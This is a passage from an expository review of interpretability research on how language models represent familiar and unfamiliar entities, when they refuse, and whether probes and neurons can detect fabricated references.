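Suppose the hidden state is (1.2, 1.6) and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The network could copy the state exactly by adding 1.2 times the first direction and 1.6 times the second, or by taking 2 times the third. The penalty is lower for the second option because it uses only one direction.

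Researchers call the dictionary's entries features. To work out what a feature represents, they look at the words on which it is active. They can also test whether it affects the model's behaviour by adding its direction to the hidden state during the computation, a method known as steering:

x_new = x + αd

The number α sets how hard they push.

### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando and colleagues took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and had Gemma 2 complete sentences about their attributes, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They labelled an entity known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. The labels are rough, because a model can guess a song's genre or a city's country. All the entities came from Wikidata, so the unknown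 ones generally exist too, and "unknown" means only that Gemma 2 got their attributes wrong.

The researchers then gave each feature a separation score: the share of known entities on which it is active minus the share of unknown ones. A feature that is active on 80% of known players and 5% of unknown players scores 0.75 for players. To find a feature that works for every type of entity, they chose the one whose lowest score across the four types was highest. They reversed the subtraction to find a feature for unknown entities in the same way. The best features were in the middle layers.

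In Gemma 2 2B, the smaller model, the feature for known entities was active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine". The feature for unknown entities was active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". Changing one letter or word in these names was enough to activate the feature for unknown entities, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to detect references that slightly alter a real title.

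Ferrando and colleagues also tried 283 songs that came out after the models' training data ended, and repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta:

| Model | "Unknown" feature active | "Known" feature active |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 13% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 53% | 6% |

The songs are real, so the "unknown" feature does not detect whether something exists. In both Gemma models, it also missed nearly half the songs, perhaps because some titles resemble older ones.

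Surprising words may be a simpler explanation for part of the "unknown" feature's activity, though probably not all of it. Ferrando and colleagues compared the features' activity with the probability of each token in ordinary web text and found correlations of at most 0.07. However, the features are inactive on more than 97% of tokens, so a correlation across all tokens would probably be low anyway. The tokens that activated the "unknown" feature were also somewhat less predictable than average.

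### From an unfamiliar name to a refusal

The researchers found these features in the base version of Gemma 2, which predicts text, and then tested them in the chat version, which developers had trained to decline some questions. They put 100 questions about unknown entities to Gemma 2 2B. Adding the "unknown" direction made the model decline almost every question. When they changed the model's weights so that no layer could write in that direction, it declined far less often. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals slightly and could make the model invent facts about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown. Post-training seems to have connected refusals to a distinction that the base model had already learned.

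The pushes were large, about twice the length of the hidden state, and the responses to one question show how crude the method is. When asked where the basketball player Leo Barnhorst was born, the unmodified model wrongly guessed Berlin, which suits his surname. With a moderate push, it replied that it had no access to such details. With a stronger push, it said it could not find him, and with a slightly stronger one, it described him as a professional soccer player.

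Steering also affected the recall of attributes. The attention heads that extract attributes normally attend more to a known name than to an unknown one. Adding the "unknown" direction reduced this attention even when the name was famous, and adding the "known" direction increased it. An unfamiliar name may therefore both make a refusal more likely and weaken the recall of attributes. The effects of steering varied between models, though. In Gemma 2 9B, the main "unknown" feature reduced attention significantly more than a random feature in only one of ten comparisons, although the second-best feature did so in nine. In Llama, adding the "known" direction did not reduce refusals.

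### Refusal as the default

In March 2025, Anthropic researchers traced a similar mechanism in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used a tool related to the sparse autoencoder to graph which features contributed to a particular word of the answer.

One question was which sport Michael Batkin plays. When the model continued a sentence about him, it wrote that he plays pickleball. As a chat assistant, it wrote an apology stating that it could find no record of him. The graph for the start of the apology contained a group of "can't answer" features. The chat format activates these features by default, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them.

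The model answered "Basketball" to the same question about Michael Jordan. His name activated features for known entities and known answers, which suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers switched on the known-answer features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features for Jordan, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical".

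Activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

### A familiar author with the wrong paper

The same researchers asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When they asked about Josh Batson, a member of their team, it replied that it could not confidently name a paper of his.

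Karpathy's name activated some of the known-entity and known-answer features, though more weakly than Jordan's. These features suppressed the "can't answer" group even though the model did not recall any of his papers. When the researchers suppressed the known-answer features strongly enough, the model declined to answer this question too.

This example clearly shows both steps in inventing a reference. The familiar name prevented a refusal, and the model then had to supply a title. It chose a probable one, since Karpathy works on deep learning and this is one of the most famous papers in that field. The author and the paper are both real and plausibly matched, but Karpathy did not write it. The model could have avoided the error only by recalling who did.

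The case also suggests another reason why invented references in published papers tend to credit prominent authors. If models decline more often when a name is unfamiliar, a larger share of the references they invent will carry familiar names. But people often ask for papers on a topic without naming an author, and one traced answer does not show what happens when the model chooses the name itself.

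### Refusals that follow other cues

A model can also decline to answer for reasons that have little to do with what it knows. For *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) wrote 784 questions about well-known facts, obscure older facts, and events after the models' training data ended. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, declined 147 questions, all about recent events. It got about two thirds of the obscure older questions wrong but declined none. For example, when asked who won the Best Actor Oscar at the 1968 ceremony, it confidently named another actor instead of Rod Steiger.

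Nearly all the questions about recent events mention a year, and Kazei wrote many of them to provoke refusals. The model therefore seems to have learned to decline questions that contain a recent date. Researchers who compared only easy old questions with new ones could have mistaken this for the model recognizing what it doesn't know.

Steering this model also changed how its answers began more often than it produced a full refusal. Kazei could make every answer begin like a refusal, but only about a third became full refusals. In the rest, the model answered anyway. Writing the opening words for the model, without changing its hidden states, produced the same proportion. Steering in the opposite direction turned most refusals into wrong answers but left correct answers intact, so the direction controlled how the reply began rather than what the model could recall. With strong steering in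 Gemma 2 2B, 87% of the refusal openings became full refusals.

Kazei found no single feature in the Qwen model that marked wrong answers in general. *HalluSAE* (2026) reports features linked to two specific errors, replacing one entity with another and substituting a number. Both results could be right, since a model might have features for some kinds of error without having a single feature that covers all of them.

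### Famous, obscure and invented names

Comparing famous names with invented ones cannot show whether a signal tracks familiarity or existence, because famous names are both familiar and real. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) therefore added a third group of real but obscure names. The study tested four sizes of Bielik, a family of Polish language models, on athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names in each category. Among athletes, for example, Robert Lewandowski is famous, while a name like "Roman Lewandowicz" is plausible but invented. The prompts asked who or what each was and requested a one-sentence answer.

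Brzezinka measured how concentrated a layer's activity was just before the model began its answer. Let pᵢ be neuron i's share of the layer's total squared activity. One of the two measures, the inverse participation ratio, is

IPR = Σ pᵢ²

and 1/IPR is roughly the number of neurons that do most of the work. If four neurons have equal shares, the IPR is 0.25 and the effective number is 4. If one has a share of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, the IPR is 0.52 and the effective number is about 2. The other measure, the entropy of the shares, also reflects how evenly the activity is spread. Neither requires labelled examples, although Brzezinka used labels to choose the best layer and measure. The table gives the resulting AUROC for athletes:

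| Comparison | 1.5B | 4.5B | 7B | 11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous and invented | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Famous and obscure | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Obscure and invented | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

The AUROC for separating famous from invented names was 0.95 to 1.00 across all four domains. Famous and obscure athletes were just as easy to separate, even though both groups are real, so the signal mainly tracks familiarity.

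Obscure and invented names looked much more alike, with an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.82 across the domains. Some of this difference may come from picking the best of many layers. When Brzezinka shuffled the labels for famous and invented athletes, the best layer still reached about 0.70 in one run out of 20. The comparison of obscure and invented athletes has the same number of names, so the smallest model's 0.70 could easily be chance. The larger models' results are harder to dismiss as chance, but they may reflect the spelling of the invented names as well as what little the models learned about the real ones.

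The models hardly ever used this signal to decline. Brzezinka collected five answers about each athlete from each model, 2,520 in all, and found two refusals and one hedged answer. In the rest, the models asserted an answer directly, even about athletes who do not exist. The request for a one-sentence answer might have discouraged refusals, but Google's Gemma-4-12B often declined when given the same prompt. It declined all five times for 28 of the 42 obscure athletes, 24 of the invented ones and 7 of the famous ones. It probably did not know some of the famous ones either, because it answered correctly every time for only seven of them. The smaller Gemma-4-E4B did not decline all five times for any athlete.

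Gemma-4-12B's refusals therefore depended roughly on how familiar a person was, not on whether the person existed. A librarian who took a refusal as a sign that a person was invented would have wrongly dismissed two thirds of the obscure athletes.

### Recognition by degrees

Familiarity is also a matter of degree. Brzezinka's second study, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), used 240 invented entities and 1,200 real Polish ones, divided into ten groups by how often people viewed their Wikipedia pages. In Bielik and PLLuM, another model family adapted to Polish, a probe's familiarity score rose with page views (average correlations of 0.28 to 0.57, depending on the model). In Gemma-4 and Alibaba's Qwen3, the correlation was at most 0.11. Additional training on Polish text seems to explain some of the difference, since the correlation was 0.28 in PLLuM-12B but 0.10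 in the model it is based on.

The probe also separated real from invented names fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93 in the largest model of each family. This is consistent with the idea that the signal does not track existence, because every real entity had a Polish Wikipedia page, so even the least popular ones could have been in the models' training data. A program given only the letters of each name reached 0.79, so spelling alone was enough to identify many of the invented ones.

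Brzezinka also steered Gemma-4-12B along a familiarity direction. Pushing one way raised its refusal rate for famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing the other way lowered its refusal rate for obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and it made up biographies for them instead. Steering with the same strength along random directions produced no refusals and often made the text incoherent.

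Whether Gemma declined to answer depended on the type of entity as well as its familiarity. In the larger dataset, it declined 52% to 64% of questions about real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of questions about cities. The largest Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen models each gave 1,600 answers and never declined.

A researcher's fame only roughly predicts whether models recognise their name. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, asked 36 models about 4,685 people and things. They counted an entity as recognised only if the model stated a specific, correct fact that it could not have guessed from the question. On average, 92% of the models recognised a named machine-learning method, but only 40% recognised a working researcher. Measures such as citation counts explained only about a fifth of the variation in recognition between researchers. A model may therefore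 recognise the method in a paper's title but not the people who wrote it. This fits earlier findings that authors are the least accurate field in generated references.

### Does the model know that it does not know?

Familiarity, existence and the reliability of an answer can come apart in several ways:

| Question | Familiar name? | Real entity? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan's sport (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | Yes | Yes | Correct answer |
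| A paper by Andrej Karpathy (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | Yes | Yes | Wrong answer |
| A paper by Josh Batson (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | No | Yes | Refusal |
| Leo Barnhorst's birthplace (Gemma 2 2B) | No | Yes | Wrong answer |
| Who an invented athlete is (Bielik) | No | No | Usually an invented biography |

Brzezinka concludes that Bielik knows what it doesn't know, but the same study shows that a model's activity can mark a name as familiar even when its answers about the person are wrong. Even the smallest model's activity separated famous athletes from the other groups almost perfectly, yet under a strict standard it described none of the 42 famous athletes correctly in all five answers. The three larger models did so for 2, 10 and 19 athletes. Under a more lenient standard, the counts for the four models were 6, 16, 24 and 33. A typical error was to identify Lewandowski correctly but add a world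 championship he never won.

Predicting such errors from the model's activity was much harder than measuring familiarity. Among the famous athletes, a probe's results varied with the model and the marking standard, from an AUROC of 0.93 in one case to no better than shuffled labels in others. Semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers disagree, reached 0.78 to 0.87 in the three larger models. But this comparison also included the obscure and invented athletes, so part of the method's success probably came from separating familiar from unfamiliar names.

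Other models carry some information about whether an answer will be right. In an earlier Gemma chat model, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that distinguished correct from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. It was also active on ordinary sentences about undisclosed or undetermined facts. Kazei found that a probe on Llama 3.2 3B predicted correctness 21 to 25 percentage points more accurately than the question's wording did. For Qwen3-1.7B, the advantage on Kazei's own questions was at most about 3 points. Llama's developers had trained it to decline questions it would confidently get wrong, which may have strengthened the signal, but Kazei did not test this.

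Models are also poor at reporting what they recognise. Li and Shi asked models which of two entities they recognised better, then compared the rankings with what each model could say about the entities. A model's rankings followed how widely the other models recognised a name (correlation about 0.6) but had almost no relation to what the model itself could say. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned towards "yes", even when it had got all of the entity's attributes wrong.

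To say that a model "knows that it does not know" is therefore an overstatement. A model's hidden states can show that a name is unfamiliar, and in some models this affects whether they decline to answer. But Bielik has such a signal and almost never declines, perhaps because nothing in its training made declining worthwhile, as with the incentives to guess. A person who knows that they lack a fact can also usually recognize the question they can't answer, whereas a model's signal for a familiar name can be strong even when the model lacks the one fact it needs.

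A fabricated reference may combine a familiar author, journal and topic. A model could recognise all three and have no memory of the paper, so a warning based on unfamiliar names would miss the most convincing fabrications.

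## Do a model's internal states reveal that a record is invented?

A warning about the reference itself would be more useful, since a model can get one field right and another wrong. Chen and colleagues collected 108,000 references to find out which fields models get wrong, then looked for such a warning for each field.

They asked nine open models for references on 50 computer science topics, without search. For each topic they requested lists of 5, 10 and 15 references in each of eight citation styles, which makes 12,000 references per model. A program compared every field with the OpenAlex index, and GPT-5.4-mini, with web search, rechecked the references that did not fully match. Two people reviewed 200 of the labels and agreed with 93% of them. The table gives the percentage of correct fields in lists of 15 for five of the models:

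| Model | Authors | Venue | Title | Year | DOI | Whole reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.1 | 38.6 | 40.2 | 40.6 | 53.5 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.1 | 23.0 | 29.1 | 27.4 | 20.0 | 2.9 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 8.2 | 25.5 | 34.1 | 33.6 | 20.4 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen2.5-32B | 13.3 | 29.2 | 35.8 | 36.5 | 18.8 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen2.5-14B | 3.4 | 12.5 | 10.9 | 21.5 | 6.4 | 0.4 |

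Authors were the least accurate field for every model and list length. Leaving DOIs aside, the venue (the journal or conference) was the next least accurate, followed by title and year, which were about equal. Chen and colleagues state that this order holds everywhere, but in their table the smaller DeepSeek model got more venues than titles right in lists of 10 and 15.

Citation style made no statistically significant difference, and no two styles differed by as much as 4 percentage points in any field. The length of the list mattered more. The base version of Qwen3-30B got 57% of titles right in lists of 5 but 33% in lists of 15. The first two references in a list were also more accurate than the rest, perhaps because models start with the papers they have memorized best. The DeepSeek models, which had extra training in step-by-step reasoning, mostly recalled less than the Qwen2.5 models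 of the same size.

Oddly, Qwen2.5-32B got the DOI right in 53.5% of references but the title in only 40.2%, so at least 13% of its references had a DOI marked correct and a wrong title. Because the program looked up the DOI first if there was one, it may have counted any working DOI as correct, even one that belongs to a different paper, and then compared the other fields with that paper.

### What do the field probes detect?

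To train their probes, Chen and colleagues put a tag around each field of a finished reference and passed the text through Qwen2.5-32B again. They recorded the hidden state of every token in a field, labelled it by whether the field was correct, and trained probes at each layer. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.92, but because they use the hidden states of the field's own tokens, this doesn't show that the model had already gone wrong before it wrote the field.

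The probes may also respond to the text more than to any information the model has stored about the paper. The year probe did best at layer 2 of 64, with an AUROC of 0.83, and declined to 0.79 near the final layer. By layer 2, a model has done little to connect a year with a particular paper. But invented references often carry recent dates, so a probe could do well by distinguishing "2023" from "2009". The authors probe never fell below 0.89, even in the early layers, and peaked at 0.935 in layer 46. Only its rise from the early layers is good evidence that it detects more than spelling. A program given only the text of the field would be a useful comparison, since Naser's text-only program did so well on whole references.

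When Chen and colleagues tested each probe on the other four fields, the AUROC fell to between 0.46 and 0.59, close to chance. A probe that recognises wrong years is therefore almost useless for recognising wrong authors. The researchers concluded that the model represents errors in each field differently. The probes transferred noticeably better in Mistral-Small-24B, so the separation between fields depends at least partly on the model.

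### Neurons linked to wrong fields

Chen and colleagues then looked for individual neurons behind these errors. Each layer of Qwen2.5-32B has 27,648 neurons in its feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. A neuron adds a fixed list of numbers to the layer's output, multiplied by the neuron's activation. They measured its contribution as

CETT = |a| × ‖w‖ ÷ ‖y‖

where a is the activation, ‖w‖ is the length of the neuron's list of numbers and ‖y‖ is the length of the layer's whole output. With an activation of 2, a list of length 0.5 and an output of length 10, the contribution is 0.1.

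They averaged this measure over the tokens of a field, which gave about 1.77 million values per field. They then trained a classifier to predict from these values whether the field was wrong, using a penalty that sets most of the classifier's weights to zero. They repeated the fit on 20 random halves of the data and kept the neurons that were selected in more than 60% of the fits and whose activity was associated with errors. This left 224 neurons for title, 78 for authors, 129 for year, 51 for venue and 30 for DOI. When they shuffled the labels, no neuron met these criteria.

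To find out whether these neurons cause errors, the researchers multiplied their activations by a factor while the model wrote new references. A factor of 0 switches a neuron off and a factor of 4 amplifies it. As a control, they switched off the same number of random neurons. Each row of the table shows the accuracy of a field after they changed that field's own neurons:

| Field | Unchanged | Switched off | Amplified 4× | Random neurons off |
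|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% | 82.8% | 4.7% | 59.9% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 23.7% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
| Year | 48.5% | 46.5% | 27.7% | 40.8% |
| Venue | 41.2% | 35.1% | 31.6% | 35.2% |
| DOI | 54.6% | 55.2% | 38.1% | 49.1% |

Amplifying the neurons' activations fourfold lowered accuracy in all five fields (p = 0.031), and doubling them lowered it in all five by 2 to 8 points. This is reasonable evidence that the neurons can cause errors, but the randomly chosen neurons used as a control were only switched off, so amplifying other neurons fourfold might do similar damage. Amplifying the title neurons also reduced author accuracy to zero and DOI accuracy to 2.4%.

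The evidence that switching the neurons off helps is weaker. It gave better results than switching off random neurons in four fields and tied in the fifth (p = 0.062). The test compares only the five fields, and with the tie left out, the lowest p-value it could give is 1/16, or 0.0625. Even a lower p-value would not have shown that switching off the targeted neurons helps. Switching off random neurons reduced accuracy in every field, so switching off the targeted ones could have given better results just by doing less harm.

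Only titles and authors improved clearly over the unchanged model, by about six percentage points each. Each condition had about 100 references (10 topics, two styles and five references per list), so the difference is about six references, which chance alone could easily produce. Changing the neurons for one field also affected other fields. Year accuracy rose to 54.5% when the researchers switched off the title neurons, but fell slightly when they switched off the year neurons. Amplifying the DOI neurons raised author accuracy to 23.7%, the same as switching off the author neurons. The experiment, which covered one model and one academic subject, doesn't establish that each field has its own set of neurons that produce its errors.

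*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had earlier made a similar claim for general questions. It reported that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons can predict hallucinations, and that they already do so before post-training. Interventions on these neurons linked them to over-compliance, a tendency to go along with a request even when that makes the answer less accurate.

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in two small Gemma models in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*. They could again predict errors from a few neurons, with an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.97 depending on the model and the questions, but the choice of neurons was partly arbitrary. In one model, the activity of 19 of the 22 selected neurons correlated strongly with that of neurons outside the selection, and no neuron was selected for all three sets of questions. Switching off nine of the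 selected neurons lowered accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6% to 47.2%, while switching off random neurons lowered it to 48.2%. If the selected neurons mainly produced false answers, switching them off should have raised accuracy. Chen and colleagues made their selection less arbitrary by repeating it on many samples, but other neurons may still carry the same information as the ones they found.

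### Wrong answers that resemble recall

Whether hidden states can expose an error may depend on how the error arose. When asked to complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of", a model may write "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu" because Obama and Chicago often appear together in its training data. For a person it has learned nothing about, it may name a commonly mentioned city. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls the first kind of error an associated hallucination and the second an unassociated one.

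They turned facts from Wikidata into 12,293 incomplete sentences and had two open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, complete them. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention from the subject's name to the later tokens and measured how much the model's prediction changed. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose a model is choosing between two cities and gives Chicago a probability of 90%. If blocking the name lowers this to 80%, the divergence is 0.01, and if it lowers it to 50%, the divergence is 0.10. They called an error "associated" if its divergence was above the average for correct answers.

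Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors. The cut-off between the two kinds of error is the average for correct answers, which is strict because some correct answers also fall below it. Some of the "unassociated" errors may therefore depend on the subject too.

The associated errors closely resembled correct answers inside the model. In both groups, the name strongly affected the final token's hidden state, and by layer 25 these states differed widely from one question to the next. The unassociated errors stayed closer together. Cheang and colleagues then trained probes to separate each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the AUROC, along with results for two simple measures that need no probe:

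| Method | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

The same difference appeared when they trained Llama to refuse. After training on unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions that led to such errors, but only 28% of those that led to associated errors. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, so the training did not separate associated errors from correct answers. Training on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for questions that led to them to only 33%.

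Associated errors are also more common on subjects people are likely to ask about. They made up 1% of Llama's answers on the least viewed subjects and 14% on the most viewed, while unassociated errors fell from 94% to 34%.

These were short sentences with one missing fact, and nobody seems to have sorted the errors in references this way. But the distinction fits references that recombine real parts. Claude's answer that Andrej Karpathy wrote a famous paper on image recognition is probably an associated error, since the name and the title both belong to deep learning. In the Holder reference, the journal is associated with the author and the topic, but article number 2389 isn't associated with either. If the findings carry over to references, a probe should detect the invented number more easily than the false pairing of a real author with a real journal. A chimeric reference whose parts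 all belong to the same small field would be the hardest to detect.

The results for single fields are consistent with this. Chen and colleagues' probes did best on authors, where models often add names unconnected with the paper, and worst on venue and year, where a typical value is a reasonable guess. But the fields also differ in many other ways.

### Can a probe raise the alarm while the model writes?

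In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as they appear in long answers. Some of their prompts asked for references or for analyses of landmark court cases.

To label every token, the researchers had Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, pick out the entities in each answer and mark them as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. They counted the last two categories as invented. A person who checked 50 entities agreed with 84% of the labels. In another test, on Wikipedia passages with 904 planted errors, Claude found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

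The probe reads the hidden state of each token near the top of the model and gives the probability that the token belongs to an invented entity. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens, because often only one part is wrong, such as the last digits of a year. In a stronger version, the researchers also trained small additions to the model's weights, known as LoRA adapters. The table gives the AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B:

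| Method | General long answers | Long medical answers | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the tokens | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Probe with LoRA adapters | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The probes did much better than simpler measures on long answers, even on medical questions that were not in their training data. On trivia, simpler measures sometimes worked just as well. For Llama-3.1-8B, the spread of the next-token probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.92 for the linear probe. Probes trained only on trivia scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers.

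Even the best probe would raise many false alarms. When set to wrongly flag 10% of the real entities in general long answers, it caught 72% of the invented ones. If 100 out of 1,000 entities were invented, it would flag 72 of these and 90 real ones, so more than half of its warnings would be wrong. Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping an answer whenever a token's score was too high. This made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing false answers meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct ones.

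They acknowledge that the method is poorly suited to errors in how real things relate to one another, because no single entity is invented. A real title with the wrong authors is an error of this kind, as is a genuine article placed in the wrong journal. Their labels for such errors sometimes covered a whole phrase, so the probes learned something about them too, but the overall scores don't show how much.

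### Why do some probes transfer and others fail?

The probes for single fields did not work on any other field, but Brzezinka's familiarity probes for one type of entity worked well on the other types, with an average AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. These results conflict only if both kinds of probe measure the same thing.

A model's internal states probably don't reveal that a record is invented. The names of a famous athlete and a famous city may leave a similar trace because both appear often in its training data, but whether a year is right depends on the particular paper it is attached to. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes for truth in general mostly fail on new tasks, because the directions they rely on differ from task to task. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, trained a probe on Tülu-3-8B to separate true from false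 general statements, which it did with an AUROC of 0.947. On citations written by the same model, the probe scored 0.434, no better than probes trained on shuffled labels.

Where researchers read the signal could also explain the difference. Brzezinka read it at the end of the question, before the model wrote anything. The field probes read the answer, where the tokens of a year have little in common with those of a surname. Even a small change of wording can make a probe work less well. Brzezinka's probe transferred poorly to cities, where the question began with "what" instead of "who", until all the questions had the same wording.

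Models seem to carry both kinds of signal. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, trained probes to detect wrong answers in 12 models and then blocked attention from the key words of the question. Some of the probes' predictions changed, while others stayed the same even when the researchers removed the question and showed the model only its answer. The predictions depended on the question more often for popular subjects and on the answer alone more often for obscure ones. Most papers are obscure, so a probe for references may have to rely mainly on the answer, where the fields differ most.

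The errors themselves may differ too. *HalluSAE* found separate features for wrong numbers and swapped names. One feature was most active when the model wrongly gave the year 1993, so it would not help detect a confusion between Newton and Einstein.

The fields may share a signal even if a probe trained on one fails to transfer to another. A probe trained only on years may rely on how recent a date is, if that predicts errors better than a general sign of error does. Training on varied examples might force it to find the general sign. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work in which truth probes transferred better after training on more than 40 datasets. Obeso and colleagues used a single probe for names, dates and citations, and it worked well overall. But its success may partly come from learning which types of entity are wrong most often, so its scores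 within each type would be more informative.

One experiment could separate several of these explanations. Researchers would give a model the titles of real papers and ask for one missing field at a time, such as the authors, journal or year, always with the same wording. They would record the hidden state at the end of each question and again at the answer, then train a probe on one field and test it on the others.

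| Probes for correctness transfer | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only at the end of the question | The position of the signal matters, because the written answers differ too much |
| At both positions | The earlier failure came from the format or the mix of errors in the references |
| At neither position | The model has no strong sign of error that all fields share |

Researchers should also train probes to predict each paper's citation count, a rough measure of familiarity. If the citation probes transfer when they read the model's state at the end of the question, and the correctness probes do not, then what a probe measures matters more than where it reads. Blocking attention from the title, as Luo and colleagues did with the key words of questions, would then show which probes depend on recognising the paper.

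### Invention or rarity?

Even a probe that works in every field may only be detecting obscurity. Models reproduce often-cited papers most accurately, so the correct references they write mostly describe well-known work. A probe trained to separate these references from invented ones can succeed by detecting how well the model has memorized a paper, and it would then flag a real but rarely cited paper as invented.

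Several results suggest that the signal may partly reflect how obscure a subject is. In Cheang and colleagues' study, a subject's page views alone separated unassociated errors from correct answers almost as well as the best probe did, with an AUROC of 0.87 against 0.93 for Llama. Obeso and colleagues labelled an entity as invented if Claude could not find enough information about it, so rare entities were more likely to get that label. In Brzezinka's models, the signal separated famous names from obscure real ones about as well as it separated them from invented ones.

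Naboulsi has come closest to testing this. The study put 900 questions to a model, requesting sources in law, science and medicine. A third of the questions had a well-known source, a third had an obscure one (usually with 2 to 49 citations), and a third had none. A program checked 4,587 citations from the model's answers, about half of which were fabricated. A probe trained on some of these citations scored 0.886 on citations from other questions. On the questions with an obscure source or none, it scored 0.895, while a probe for question difficulty scored only 0.530.

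This suggests that the probe detects more than the difficulty of the question. But the measure of difficulty was crude, since it recorded only how often a related model gave any citation in four attempts. More importantly, the test controlled for the difficulty of the question but not for the fame of the cited paper. A model asked for an obscure source may cite a famous paper on the same subject, so the probe could still be separating famous papers from invented ones. The result also comes from one small model, with its weights compressed to fit on a home computer's graphics card.

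A better control would match each invented reference with a real but obscure one. The two should share a subject, year and type of venue, and have titles of similar length and equally well-known authors. Researchers would give the model both references instead of letting it choose what to cite. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) used a comparable set of questions about places, with groups that included obviously invented names, real but obscure facts, and real names that sound invented, such as Vanuatu. For references, the last group might contain genuine papers with generic titles or authors with stock names.

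If a probe trained on ordinary references scored 0.9 on famous papers but 0.5 on the matched pairs, it would be detecting rarity. A high score on the matched pairs would be stronger evidence that it detects invention, but could still come from the wording. Testing the probe on papers published after the model's training data ends would help settle this. The model cannot have stored anything about those papers, so a probe that separates them from equally recent invented ones must be using the text or general knowledge of the field. The probe would show that it draws on a memory of the paper itself only if it did better on older papers than on these new ones.

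A probe cannot recover a memory of a paper that left no trace in the model during training. A detector based on hidden states will therefore always have some trouble with the least-known work, and it will tend to flag references to the same little-known authors as a detector based on plausibility.

### Finished documents

A company can monitor its own model's internal states as the model writes, but an editor with only the manuscript would have to know which model wrote it and have access to that model's internals.

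However, a different model can also detect errors by reading the finished text. When Obeso and colleagues used a probe on one model to check another model's answers, the AUROC was usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when the probe checked answers from its own model. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (Gupta and Buscaldi, 2026) also found that an outside model, even a smaller one, can locate the start of an error as well as the model that made it, though the tests used small models.

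Obeso and colleagues found that all their probes did worse on text from larger models. They suggest that larger models state true facts that the smaller model reading the text never learned, so it has trouble recognising them as true. An editor who ran a specialist's bibliography through an open model could expect the same problem with real but obscure papers.

Giving the probed model the evidence avoids some of this. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) had a separate model read an answer together with the passages it was supposed to be based on. Probes on four such reader models detected unsupported answers from six other models with an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.89. Asking the same readers whether the answer was supported did much worse, with an AUROC of 0.42 to 0.73. But this method tests whether an answer agrees with the supplied passages, not whether a cited work exists,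 which anyone who has found the work to supply it already knows.
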